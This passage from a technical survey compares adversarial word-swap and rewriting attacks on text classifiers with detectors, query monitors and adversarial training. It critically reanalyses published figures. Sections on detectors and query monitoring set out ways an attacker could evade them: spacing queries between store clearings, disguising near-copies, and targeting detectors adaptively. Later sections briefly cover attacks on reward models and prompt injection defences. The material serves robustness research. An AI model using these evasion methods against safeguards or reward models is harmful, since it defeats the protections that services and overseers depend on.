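Other savings over deletion ranking range from 28% for GPT-2 on IMDB to 3% for DistilBERT on Yelp. Against Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model and the newest tested, the best variant saved about 3% on both IMDB and AG's News. These averages count only successful attacks.

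Saving queries can also mean changing more words. The CLARE attack, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them, averaged 29,460 queries per IMDB review against DistilBERT and changed 1% of the words. PWWS used 1,498 queries and changed 5%, while a version of Hybrid Select used 362 and changed 9%.

### Learning which swaps work

A bigger saving comes from reusing what earlier attacks found. Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, ran PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and gave each possible swap the score

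A = P × I,

where P is the share of a word's occurrences in which PWWS made that swap, and I is the average fall in the model's output for the correct label. Suppose that "great" occurs 200 times in positive reviews, and PWWS replaces it with "grand" 50 times, lowering the output by 0.4 on average. The score is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. They compute separate scores for each label, since "good" matters in positive reviews and "bad" in negative ones.

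The method uses only labels when it attacks a new text. It makes the swaps in order of their scores and checks the label after each one. If the label never changes, it tries further swaps at random, favouring high scores. Once it succeeds, it restores the words that it didn't need to change.

Against BERT on IMDB, the new method succeeded on 99.9% of reviews with an average of 28 queries. PWWS needed 4,681 queries and a particle swarm 10,120, with similar success rates. On MR, which has short sentences, the new method needed 25 queries and PWWS 398, and both succeeded about 89% of the time. The particle swarm succeeded on 99.4% but took 1,726 queries.

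These savings depend partly on the baseline's settings. PWWS used three times as many queries on IMDB here as in Belde and colleagues' test, perhaps because its synonym lists were longer.

They also leave out the preparation. If each of the 10,000 training texts took as many queries as a test review did, collecting the scores took about 47 million queries. An attacker who sent all of those to the victim would have to attack about 10,000 further reviews to save as many queries as the preparation used. The method makes more sense for someone who can collect the scores on a copy or a surrogate. It then moves work to the attacker's hardware, as GBDA does, but GBDA starts its optimisation again for each text, while the scores can be reused for any number of texts.

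Yu and colleagues also tried a version that replaces a quarter of the words without sending any queries. It fooled BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 68.3% of MR sentences. A quarter of a long review is more than 50 words, so the generous limit probably explains much of the high IMDB rate.

### Rewriting by language models

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite whole claims instead of swapping individual words. The attack targeted systems that check claims against retrieved evidence and return only "true" or "false". With at most ten queries per claim, the rewrites succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against systems that use modern language models. Word-level attacks prepared on surrogate models succeeded at most 3.9% of the time.

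Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. Those attacks need probabilities, which the victims do not reveal, so they had to run entirely on surrogates. A system with several parts is hard to imitate, since a surrogate for the final classifier does not show which evidence the victim will retrieve. None of the older attacks the paper names, such as TextFooler and CLARE, optimises embeddings, but GBDA and T-PGD would face the same difficulty.

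Here too, the ten queries are only part of the computing. Each round calls a language model to write the new version and, after a failure, calls it again to revise the instructions. The method also has to check every rewrite for meaning and fluency. Bethany and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker with very few queries may do better to use computing for rewriting than for gradients, at least against this kind of system.

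### When embedding search pays

Where the victim charges for queries, a surrogate reduces the total cost when

queries saved × price per query > optimisation cost per text + (cost of the surrogate ÷ number of texts).

If 1,000 queries cost $0.50 to $1, in line with the earlier estimate for commercial cloud services, GBDA's saving over TextFooler on an IMDB review is worth about $0.51 to $1.02. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, 20 seconds of optimisation costs about one cent. A surrogate that cost $10 to train would therefore pay for itself after 10 to 20 reviews. For MNLI hypotheses, the saving over TextFooler is worth only 2 to 4 cents, so the attacker would need about 300 to 1,000 texts to break even. GBDA saves no queries over BERT-ATTACK on MNLI, so in that comparison the surrogate never pays for itself.

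Under a strict rate limit, whether an attack can finish matters more than its price. With 100 queries, TextFooler can't rank all the words of a 200-word review, while GBDA can test 100 complete candidates. This advantage depends on the surrogate model making mistakes similar to the victim's.

Having many texts to attack helps GBDA only by spreading the computing needed to train the surrogate over more texts. For many texts on one task, learned word preferences seem to need fewer queries than GBDA (28 per IMDB review against 116), although the two tests used different copies of BERT. If the victim returns probabilities and the texts are short, BERT-ATTACK is hard to beat on either queries or time.

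## Can readers or automatic detectors notice the altered text?

A reader could catch a word-level attack, and so could a program that inspects the text before the victim model's answer takes effect or a service that compares the text with earlier queries. These checks detect different things, so a text that gets past one may be easy to catch with another.

### What readers make of the texts

Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD, the attack that decodes perturbed hidden states into words, on human readers. They shuffled 100 original film review sentences from SST-2 with 100 texts from T-PGD and 100 from BERT-ATTACK. Three judges, who didn't know the source of each text, labelled all 300 as positive or negative and rated their grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

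| Source | Judges gave the original label | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sentences | 92% | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 48% | 3.41 |

Both attacks lowered the fluency rating by more than a point, so readers probably notice that something is wrong. The study doesn't measure this directly, because the judges rated the sentences but didn't have to say whether anyone had altered them. The 0.11 gap between the two attacks is too small to mean much with three judges.

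The labels that judges gave the altered texts matter more. SST-2 has only two labels, so a judge who rejects the original one picks the same label as the fooled model. Judges did this for about half of BERT-ATTACK's texts. These are not valid adversarial texts, because the attack either changed the meaning, in which case the model may have been right, or garbled the sentence so badly that the judges were guessing.

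Raw success rates therefore overstate how weak the victim model is. If the judged texts are typical, T-PGD made a valid attack on only about 66% of SST-2 sentences, rather than 97.0%, and BERT-ATTACK on about 43%, rather than 90.4%. These estimates are slightly low, because the judges also disagreed with the label of 8% of unaltered sentences. Allowing for that raises them to about 72% and 47%.

TextGrad did worse with readers, who gave the original label to only 43.5% of its texts. Hou and colleagues compared it with BAE because BAE's texts had the best perplexity among the older attacks. In the same test, the annotators gave the original label to 39.75% of BAE's versions of the same 100 sentences. For both attacks, the annotators chose the fooled model's label more often than the original one.

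Hou and colleagues conclude that TextGrad's texts are slightly better, but a gap of under four points on 100 sentences could easily be chance. The annotators also saw no unaltered sentences, so the study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed with the labels anyway. The 43.5% isn't directly comparable with T-PGD's 68%, because the judges and sentences were different.

### Fewer changed words or more ordinary ones

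A detector normally doesn't have the original text, so it can't count the changed words, though each change gives it another chance to find something odd. Perplexity is easier to check because any language model can compute it from the altered text alone.

The two measures can conflict. These are Yuan and colleagues' results for attacks on XLNet with SST-2 sentences, using GPT-2 to measure perplexity.

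| Attack | Words changed | Average rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 14.8% | 335 |
| Particle swarm | 16.0% | 499 |
| TextFooler | 20.2% | 541 |
| PWWS | 20.2% | 744 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 23.8% | 384 |
| GBDA | 45.0% | 28 |

GBDA changed three times as many words as T-PGD but raised perplexity by only a twelfth as much. GBDA's fluency penalty covers the whole text, so it can make a sentence look ordinary by rewriting nearly half of it. Perplexity does not measure whether the text keeps its original meaning.

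In Yuan and colleagues' tests on three datasets and four victim models, GBDA raised perplexity less than T-PGD in 10 of 12 cases. Against BERT on AG's News, T-PGD raised it by 625, the most of the six attacks. Their table therefore doesn't support their claim that T-PGD produces the lowest perplexity on MNLI and AG's News.

Some of these texts would be even harder to detect with a grammar checker. On MNLI, an automatic checker found about one error fewer in the texts T-PGD produced to attack BERT than in the originals. But on SST-2, T-PGD added 0.6 to 0.7 errors per text, more than most of the other attacks.

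Hou and colleagues report the perplexity of the altered texts rather than the rise in perplexity, so their figures can't be compared directly with Yuan and colleagues'. The victim model here is BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | Bayesian attack | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 431 | 287 | 421 | 314 | 266 |
| MNLI | 320 | 196 | 347 | 290 | 193 |
| RTE | 402 | 240 | 361 | 471 | 203 |
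| QNLI | 400 | 324 | 499 | 1,473 | 298 |
| AG's News | 487 | 519 | 147 | 457 | 303 |

TextGrad has the lowest perplexity on four of the five datasets, although its lead over BAE on MNLI is tiny. On AG's News, the Bayesian attack has half TextGrad's perplexity and nearly the same success rate, without using gradients. GBDA's perplexity on QNLI is about three times the next highest, despite its fluency penalty.

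The comparison also somewhat favours TextGrad, which selects its final text by GPT-2 perplexity, because Hou and colleagues score the results with a larger version of GPT-2.

### GradMLMD

A detector can also test how much the victim model's answer depends on particular words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such detector, GradMLMD. It needs the victim model's gradients, which the model's owner has.

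1. Run the text through the victim model and compute the gradient of the loss for the label it gives. Rank the words by the length of their gradients and keep the top 30%.
2. Mask one of these words and have RoBERTa suggest three words for the gap, which gives three new texts. Do the same for each of the other words kept.
3. Run all the new texts through the victim model and count how many get a different label. Divide this count by three times the number of words in the original text.
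4. Flag the text if the result is above a threshold.

For a 40-word news item, the detector masks 12 words and tests 36 new texts. If nine of them get a different label, the score is 9/120 = 0.075. An ordinary news item usually scores close to zero, because replacing one word with another that fits rarely changes the topic. In an adversarial text, the wrong label often depends on a few odd words, so replacing one of them with a more natural word can bring back the original label.

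Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on a set of ordinary and adversarial texts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The defender therefore needs some adversarial texts in advance, though not necessarily from the attack they later face.

On test sets with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial texts, the detector correctly classified 97.9% of texts from AG's News, 95.0% from IMDB and 86.8% from SST-2 when TextFooler attacked BERT. SST-2's short sentences are probably harder because one word can determine the sentiment. For example, if RoBERTa fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "bad" instead of "great", the label of an unaltered review should change.

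The refilling step helps. On AG's News, leaving the gaps masked lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 94.7%. Skipping 70% of the words lowered accuracy very little compared with an earlier version that masked every word.

The paper reports accuracy and F1 but no false-alarm rate. If the errors on SST-2 were split evenly between false alarms and missed attacks, the detector would flag about 13% of ordinary sentences. The actual rate can't be worked out reliably from the published figures, because some pairs of accuracy and F1 are impossible for a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and altered texts. For TextFooler on AG's News, the paper gives an accuracy of 97.9% and an F1 of 0.981, but the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is about 0.980. Even this small discrepancy could matter, because the error rates are also small.

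None of the four attacks in these tests optimises embeddings. PWWS and TextFooler swap words by greedy search, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug mostly alter characters. This matters because Zhang and colleagues attribute their success against TextFooler partly to its greedy search stopping as soon as the label flips. The resulting texts lie just past the decision boundary, so undoing one change is often enough to flip the label back.

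GBDA and MANGO keep optimising until the victim model scores the wrong label clearly above the right one. Refilling one word at a time may then leave the wrong label in place, so GradMLMD's score would stay low. T-PGD stops at the first text that fools the victim and passes its similarity test, so GradMLMD would probably detect T-PGD's texts more easily than GBDA's.

### RTD-Guard

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the replaced words directly. It uses ELECTRA, a 2020 language model that was trained to identify which tokens in ordinary text had been replaced by a small masked language model. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without further training.

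1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token in the text, the probability that something has replaced the original.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the victim model with the text as it arrived and with the masked version.
4. It takes the label that the victim gave the text as it arrived, measures how far that label's probability has moved, and squares the difference. If the result is above a threshold, it flags the text. The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a shift of 0.3.

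In one of their examples, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The victim model's answer moved from "Sci/Tech" at 97% to "World" at 54%. ELECTRA picked out all three replacements and one unaltered word. With those four words masked, the model gave "Sci/Tech" 96%, so "World" had at most 4%. The probability of "World" therefore fell by at least 0.50, the square of this shift was at least 0.25, and the detector flagged the text.

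Readers would hardly need a detector for some of these texts. In another example, a three-year-old Russian orphan called Victoria becomes "Three-year-old Clockwork".

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with several other detectors, including one that flags texts with a high perplexity under GPT-2. They used four attacks on BERT, including TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency. The table gives the share of adversarial texts that each detector caught when it also flagged 10% of ordinary texts.

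| Dataset and detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| AG's News, RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB, perplexity | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| IMDB, RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp, perplexity | 39.8% | 37.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, RTD-Guard | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

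RTD-Guard is also fast. It checked 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the perplexity detector.

However, a false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most services. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the detector flags about 100 ordinary texts for every attack it catches. Even at a rate of 2%, it would flag about 20. A service could respond mildly, for example by sending flagged texts to a human moderator, but it couldn't reasonably block them all.

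The tests also leave out short sentences. The median text has 44 words on AG's News and more than 150 on IMDB and Yelp. In a 17-word sentence from SST-2, masking five tokens would remove nearly a third of the text and might shift the model's confidence even if the sentence were unaltered.

### Does a fluency penalty help an attack hide?

Making the altered text more fluent seems to help it evade a detector that measures fluency by perplexity. On Yelp, the detector caught 40% of TextFooler's texts but only 14% of those from TF-adj, a version with extra fluency and grammar rules. Flagging texts at random would have caught 10%. The detector did nearly as badly against BAE, which takes its replacements from a masked language model.

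Neither attack was aimed specifically at GPT-2. An attacker who knew that a service checked GPT-2's perplexity could add it to the loss, as GBDA does with another language model, or use it to select among candidates, as TextGrad does. This should make evasion easier, though GBDA's result on QNLI shows that a fluency penalty doesn't guarantee low perplexity.

The same attacks gained almost nothing against RTD-Guard. Perplexity is a property of the whole text, and a few well-chosen swaps may barely change it. RTD-Guard's ELECTRA model scores each token separately and was trained to find words that a masked language model had inserted. BAE makes almost exactly this kind of replacement, as does T-PGD, which decodes its words with BERT's masked-language-model head. RTD-Guard or a similar detector might therefore work well against T-PGD, even though T-PGD's penalty keeps the decoded text close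 to the original.

But an attacker could target RTD-Guard too. ELECTRA uses the same vocabulary as the lowercase version of BERT, so GBDA could feed its mixtures of tokens into ELECTRA and add the estimated replacement probabilities to its loss. The attacker could also require a larger margin, so that the classifier still gives the wrong label when the detector masks five tokens. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this attack or any other that optimises embeddings.

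Zhang and colleagues discuss such adaptive attacks but don't test one. They argue that evading GradMLMD requires text that looks normal to a masked language model, which conflicts with making the victim model misclassify it. An attacker might still manage both, because GradMLMD checks whether the label changes when the masked language model refills masked words, and a fluent text misclassified by a large margin could keep its wrong label through every refill. The near-perfect detection rates for both detectors apply to attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

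### Watching the queries

A service can also look for signs of an attacker's search instead of examining the wording. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. An attacker searching for the decision boundary sends many versions of the same input, which ordinary users rarely do.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a monitor that extracts features from each query and compares them with those of stored past queries. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service can reject the new query or ban the account.

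Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, reduced the computation needed for the comparison by storing a short fingerprint of each image. The fingerprint consists of hashes of many small pieces of the image, so two images with most pieces in common have mostly the same hashes. The monitor compares each query with those from all accounts, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it. For most of the image attacks they tried, which need thousands of queries, the first alarm came after two to six queries.

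The 2020 version of *Blacklight* left text for future work, and the final version (2022) extends the method to text classification. No one seems to have published a test of query monitoring on a live text service.

Greedy search sends hundreds of texts that differ from one another by a word or two, so a monitor that stores every run of five consecutive words could match them. A 200-word review has 196 such runs, and swapping one word changes at most five of them, so at least 97% stay the same. In a 17-word sentence, one swap can change five of the 13 runs, but the other eight still give a clear match.

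Attacks that take their gradients from a surrogate model send fewer queries, but their queries also resemble each other. GBDA draws all its candidates from one set of probabilities, so they share most of their words even when they differ a lot from the original. T-PGD sends a candidate only if it is more similar to the original than every earlier one. GBDA averages 43 queries per Yelp review, compared with TextFooler's 743, but this reduction wouldn't help much against a monitor that reacts to the second or third near-copy.

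Fewer queries do help an attacker who can wait. Li and colleagues assume that the service clears its store of past queries every day or two to save space. If an attacker sent only one query between clearings, the service would have no earlier query to match it against. With daily clearing, 43 queries would take about six weeks and 743 about two years.

An attacker can avoid such monitoring by completing the attack on the surrogate and sending the target only the result. These transfer attacks succeed much less often, as the results for TextGrad and T-PGD showed. *AdvQDet* (2024), a later monitor for images, concentrates on attacks that query the target repeatedly and leaves transfer attacks aside.

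Building the surrogate can also leave traces if the attacker trains it on the victim model's answers, because the attacker must query the victim to get them. Some methods for copying a model send series of similar queries, and monitors exist that look for such series. But Yuan and colleagues trained their surrogates on labelled reviews, which requires no queries to the victim.

### Innocent near-copies

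Monitors that look for similar queries can wrongly flag ordinary users whose inputs are alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises monitors that compare queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can look alike and an attacker can adjust each step to stay under the threshold. For images, the standard example is a security camera that sends nearly identical frames. A text service would probably see even more near-copies, such as form letters, reposted messages and resubmitted drafts with small edits.

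Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check that runs after their monitor finds a group of similar queries. It examines how the model's class probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probabilities follow a pattern over time. Camera frames should show no such dependence. On image attacks, the method caught up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, while the older monitors tested caught up to 97% with up to 42% false alarms.

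The second check should work against TextFooler, whose swaps lower the correct label's probability step by step. It would probably work less well against GBDA with a surrogate, which finishes optimising before its first query and then draws each text independently. The probabilities would therefore vary at random, much like those of harmless near-copies. A monitor that relies on both checks might detect the similarity but still clear the attacker.

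Lee and colleagues also note that fast fingerprints only approximate the similarity a monitor is meant to measure. They hid an attack from Blacklight by building image queries that were close to each other but had different fingerprints. A text attacker could try something similar by adding unrelated sentences or changing words that don't affect the label. Only the final text has to read naturally and keep its meaning, so the attacker can disguise the earlier queries crudely, as long as the search still works.

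## Can training on embedding-space attacks make a model more robust?

Detectors leave the victim model as it is. A developer can instead attack the model during training and teach it to give the correct label anyway, which is called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even under the worst allowed perturbation:

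min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model, X contains a text's embeddings, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation finds an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. The weights change at every training step, so an attack that worked earlier may stop working, and the developer has to keep running new attacks.

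That makes computing time the main constraint. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with K steps needs K forward and backward passes, while an ordinary training step needs one. Attacks that produce real text take far longer. At TextGrad's 3.7 seconds per text, attacking each of the 67,000 training sentences in SST-2 once would take nearly three days.

Each backward pass in PGD training can give the gradient for the weights as well as for the embeddings, with almost no extra computation. The standard method uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation, but *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from K perturbed versions of each text. FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security, and it raised BERT's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests,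 from 78.3 to 79.4.

### Perturbed embeddings or real words

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training on a small BERT. The table gives results for IMDB reviews, with attack success averaged over TextFooler, BAE, a particle swarm attack and A2T, which uses gradients to choose the words it replaces.

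| Training | Time | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 min | 63.8% | 93.5% |
| PGD on embeddings | 158 min | 66.2% | 93.8% |
| Word swaps from A2T | 1,601 min | 59.5% | 92.6% |
| Word swaps from BERT-ATTACK | 1,495 min | 52.6% | 92.6% |
| Back-translation | 211 min | 41.6% | 93.4% |

PGD training took twice as long as standard training and slightly improved accuracy, but it did not make the model more robust overall. The A2T attack's success rate fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, while the TextFooler attack's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. Training on real word swaps helped somewhat but took about 20 times as long as standard training.

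In Altinisik and colleagues' IMDB results, back-translation improved robustness more than training on real swaps did, with about a seventh of the computation. These results don't support their conclusion that training on real swaps gives the best robustness. Back-translation involves no attack; it adds copies of the training texts that a program has translated into another language and back. On the shorter MR sentences, back-translation and the two kinds of word swap were about equal.

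Training on embeddings does little against word swaps, probably because the perturbations in these experiments are much too small to reach the altered texts. Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, give the average distance between two words' embeddings in BERT as 1.48, about 500 times as far. Synonyms are closer together than average words, but not 500 times closer. Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations strictly stronger than text attacks because they can reach points that no text can, but for that to be true they would also have to reach every altered text.

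ASCC, a 2021 method, limits its search to the convex hull of each word's synonyms, which includes the synonyms themselves, and uses gradients to find the most damaging point there. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ASCC raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack on IMDB from 0.6% to 74.0%, but it did much worse with BERT.

### Training on TextGrad

Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 in several ways and attacked each version. They ran TextGrad for only five steps during training to reduce computation, then tested with 20 steps and up to ten restarts. The table shows the accuracy of each version.

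| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| PGD | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

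The 50.6% comes from testing a model on the attack it trained against. The other attacks are a fairer test, and TextGrad training more than triples accuracy under BAE and doubles it under TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. But BERT-ATTACK still fools the model on about two thirds of the sentences it would otherwise get right, and the model makes nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered text as it did before this training.

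Part of that loss may come from wrong labels. Training gives every altered text its original label, but readers rejected that label for more than half of TextGrad's successful texts. A model that learns to call those texts positive may also learn to ignore words that make a review negative. The test has the same problem, because it counts the original label as correct even when readers would change it.

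Hou and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size for PGD and FreeLB, but the number of steps still restricts how large the perturbations can get. If each step has a fixed length, as in FreeLB's formula, five PGD steps of 0.03 move a whole sentence's embeddings by at most 0.15.

The ASCC result needs a different explanation. GBDA succeeded on 85.7% of SST-2 sentences against standard BERT but only 27.7% against the ASCC version, while TextGrad's success rate hardly changed (93.5% and 92.0%). Only GBDA searches with mixtures of tokens, so ASCC may have made the model resistant to mixtures but not to actual words. Uninformative gradients could also explain GBDA's drop, but HotFlip, which relies on gradients at real words, did slightly better against the ASCC version than against standard BERT.

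### False robustness from extreme confidence

Sometimes a model looks robust only because the attacker's search has stopped working. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that this happens when a model is far too confident or not nearly confident enough.

As in Gumbel-softmax, a temperature T (normally 1) divides a classifier's scores before they become probabilities. Suppose the correct label scores 4 and the wrong one scores 1. At T = 1, the correct label has a probability of 95.3%. If swapping a word lowers its score to 3, the probability drops to 88.1%, so the attacker can see that the swap helped. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The swap has brought the model just as close to a mistake, but the attacker sees no change, and the gradient of −log p is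 practically zero. A very high temperature also hides the change, because it pushes both labels' probabilities towards 50%.

Changing the temperature never changes which label has the highest score, so a text that fools the model at one temperature fools it at all of them. An easy check for an evaluator is to choose the temperature that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled, unaltered texts, attack the rescaled model, and then try the resulting texts on the original model.

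Raina and colleagues did this with DeBERTa, a 2020 successor to BERT, on sentences from film reviews. The standard model's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8%.

| Overconfident model | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model at a low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Standard training, normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
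| ASCC training, normalised gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% |

The first model is the standard one with rescaled scores, so its apparent threefold gain must be false. The other three became overconfident because their training rescaled every gradient to the same length. Gradients normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but these did not, which is probably why training kept pushing the scores apart. A developer could introduce this overconfidence by accident and report a large improvement in robustness.

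For underconfident models, fitting the temperature to unaltered texts did not work well. Searching instead for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%.

Raina and colleagues also found a modest gain that remained after recalibration. Training at T = 200 brings the probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn much larger gaps between the scores. Combining this with normalised gradients raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by one percentage point. The combination beat PGD training under all four attacks they tried, and it needs no attacks during training.

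This problem should affect TextGrad and GBDA less, because their margin losses use the scores before the softmax. Rescaling those scores changes the length of the margin's gradient but not its direction.

### Can a proof replace the attack?

A model that withstands many attacks may still fail against another. Certified methods try to prove that no allowed swap can change the label. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues used in 2019, starts with a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms and computes lower and upper bounds on every later value in the network. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case within those bounds, the proof succeeds.

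However, the worst case in the box is often one that no real substitution can produce. In the earlier example, a word at (0, 0) has one synonym, at (1, 1). If the next layer computes 2a − b from the two coordinates, the real words give 0 and 1, but the box allows anything from −1 to 2. This overestimate grows from layer to layer, and Yang, Wang and He left interval bounds out of their BERT experiments because the bounds were too loose to be useful there.

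Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how fast the output can change instead. Let M_j be at least as large as the rate at which an output F changes with input number j, anywhere in the input space. Then

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j·|δ_j|.

Suppose F, the correct label's lead over the wrong one, starts at 1, and the entries of M = (2, 1) are the maximum rates at which F can change with each of two input numbers. If a swap changes those numbers by 0.2 and 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so it stays positive and the label can't change. Training adds the entries of M to the loss, which pushes the model towards smaller rates.

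S-GBT, the 2026 method of Bouri and colleagues, also limits curvature, meaning how fast those rates themselves change. If T_jk is the limit on the second derivative for inputs j and k, the bound becomes

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j·|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk·|δ_j|·|δ_k|.

The second sum makes this guarantee looser, although they describe it as tighter. M already covers every point in the input space, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own. In the example, adding the second sum raises the limit from 0.7 to 0.825 if every T_jk is 1. The curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual gradient at x, which can be much smaller than M. Penalising curvature may still make a model more robust in practice, but attacks are needed to test that.

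The published results come from such tests. S-GBT's "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% is its accuracy under a particle swarm attack, measured on a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Bouri and colleagues report that this is 23.4 points above the best earlier method. However, they attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, and the model classifies just 63.3% of texts correctly. Their figures for ASCC and interval bounds match those of Yang, Wang and He, who attacked randomly chosen texts. The last column below puts the methods on the same basis. FTML is Yang, Wang and He's own method, which pulls synonyms' embeddings together during training.

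| Training | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under attack | Estimated accuracy on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| ASCC | 69.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| FTML | 69.4% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

S-GBT still does far better than standard training, but most of its lead disappears. It does better with a recurrent network on IMDB, where the same calculation gives about 82% under the particle swarm attack, compared with 79% for FTML.

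S-GBT exists only for convolutional networks and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network), both much smaller than current language models. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the bound only for the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't cover a swap in the middle of a text.

### Rerankers, reward models and chat models

Researchers have returned to embedding-space training for large language models, again because text attacks take too much compute to run during training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, extend it by giving more weight to the examples on which the attack does the most damage. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It analyses a simplified linear transformer and finds that larger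 embedding perturbations in training give a better bound on the model's error under attacks made of real tokens.

In practice, though, embedding-space training can work less well than training on text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over a model. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on a fixed set of text attacks reduced the injections' success rate to 1.8%, while six versions of embedding-space training left it between 2.2% and 7.0%.

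The February 2026 study by Tamber and colleagues is closer to word-level attacks. They trained rerankers, which sort search results, and reward models, which score a language model's answers. An attack on a reward model edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. The researchers also inserted irrelevant sentences into good answers, a change that should never raise the score. The table shows success rates against a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, with the average number of edits in brackets. Each failed attack counts as 512 edits.

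| Training | HotFlip swaps | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| PGD on embeddings | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| HotFlip swaps | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training with PGD makes attacks slightly harder, but here even training on inserted sentences protects better against word swaps. The combined method, which adds simple character and word edits to the other three, is the most robust overall. Masked-language-model swaps still succeed against it 97% of the time, though they need more edits. The number of edits is more informative than the success rate because these attacks have a very large budget and don't have to preserve the text's meaning.

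Protection against one attack doesn't always carry over to another. Training the reranker on inserted sentences cut the success rate of sentence-insertion attacks from 21.1% to 0.2%, but made HotFlip slightly easier, as it then needed 52 edits instead of 62. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training.

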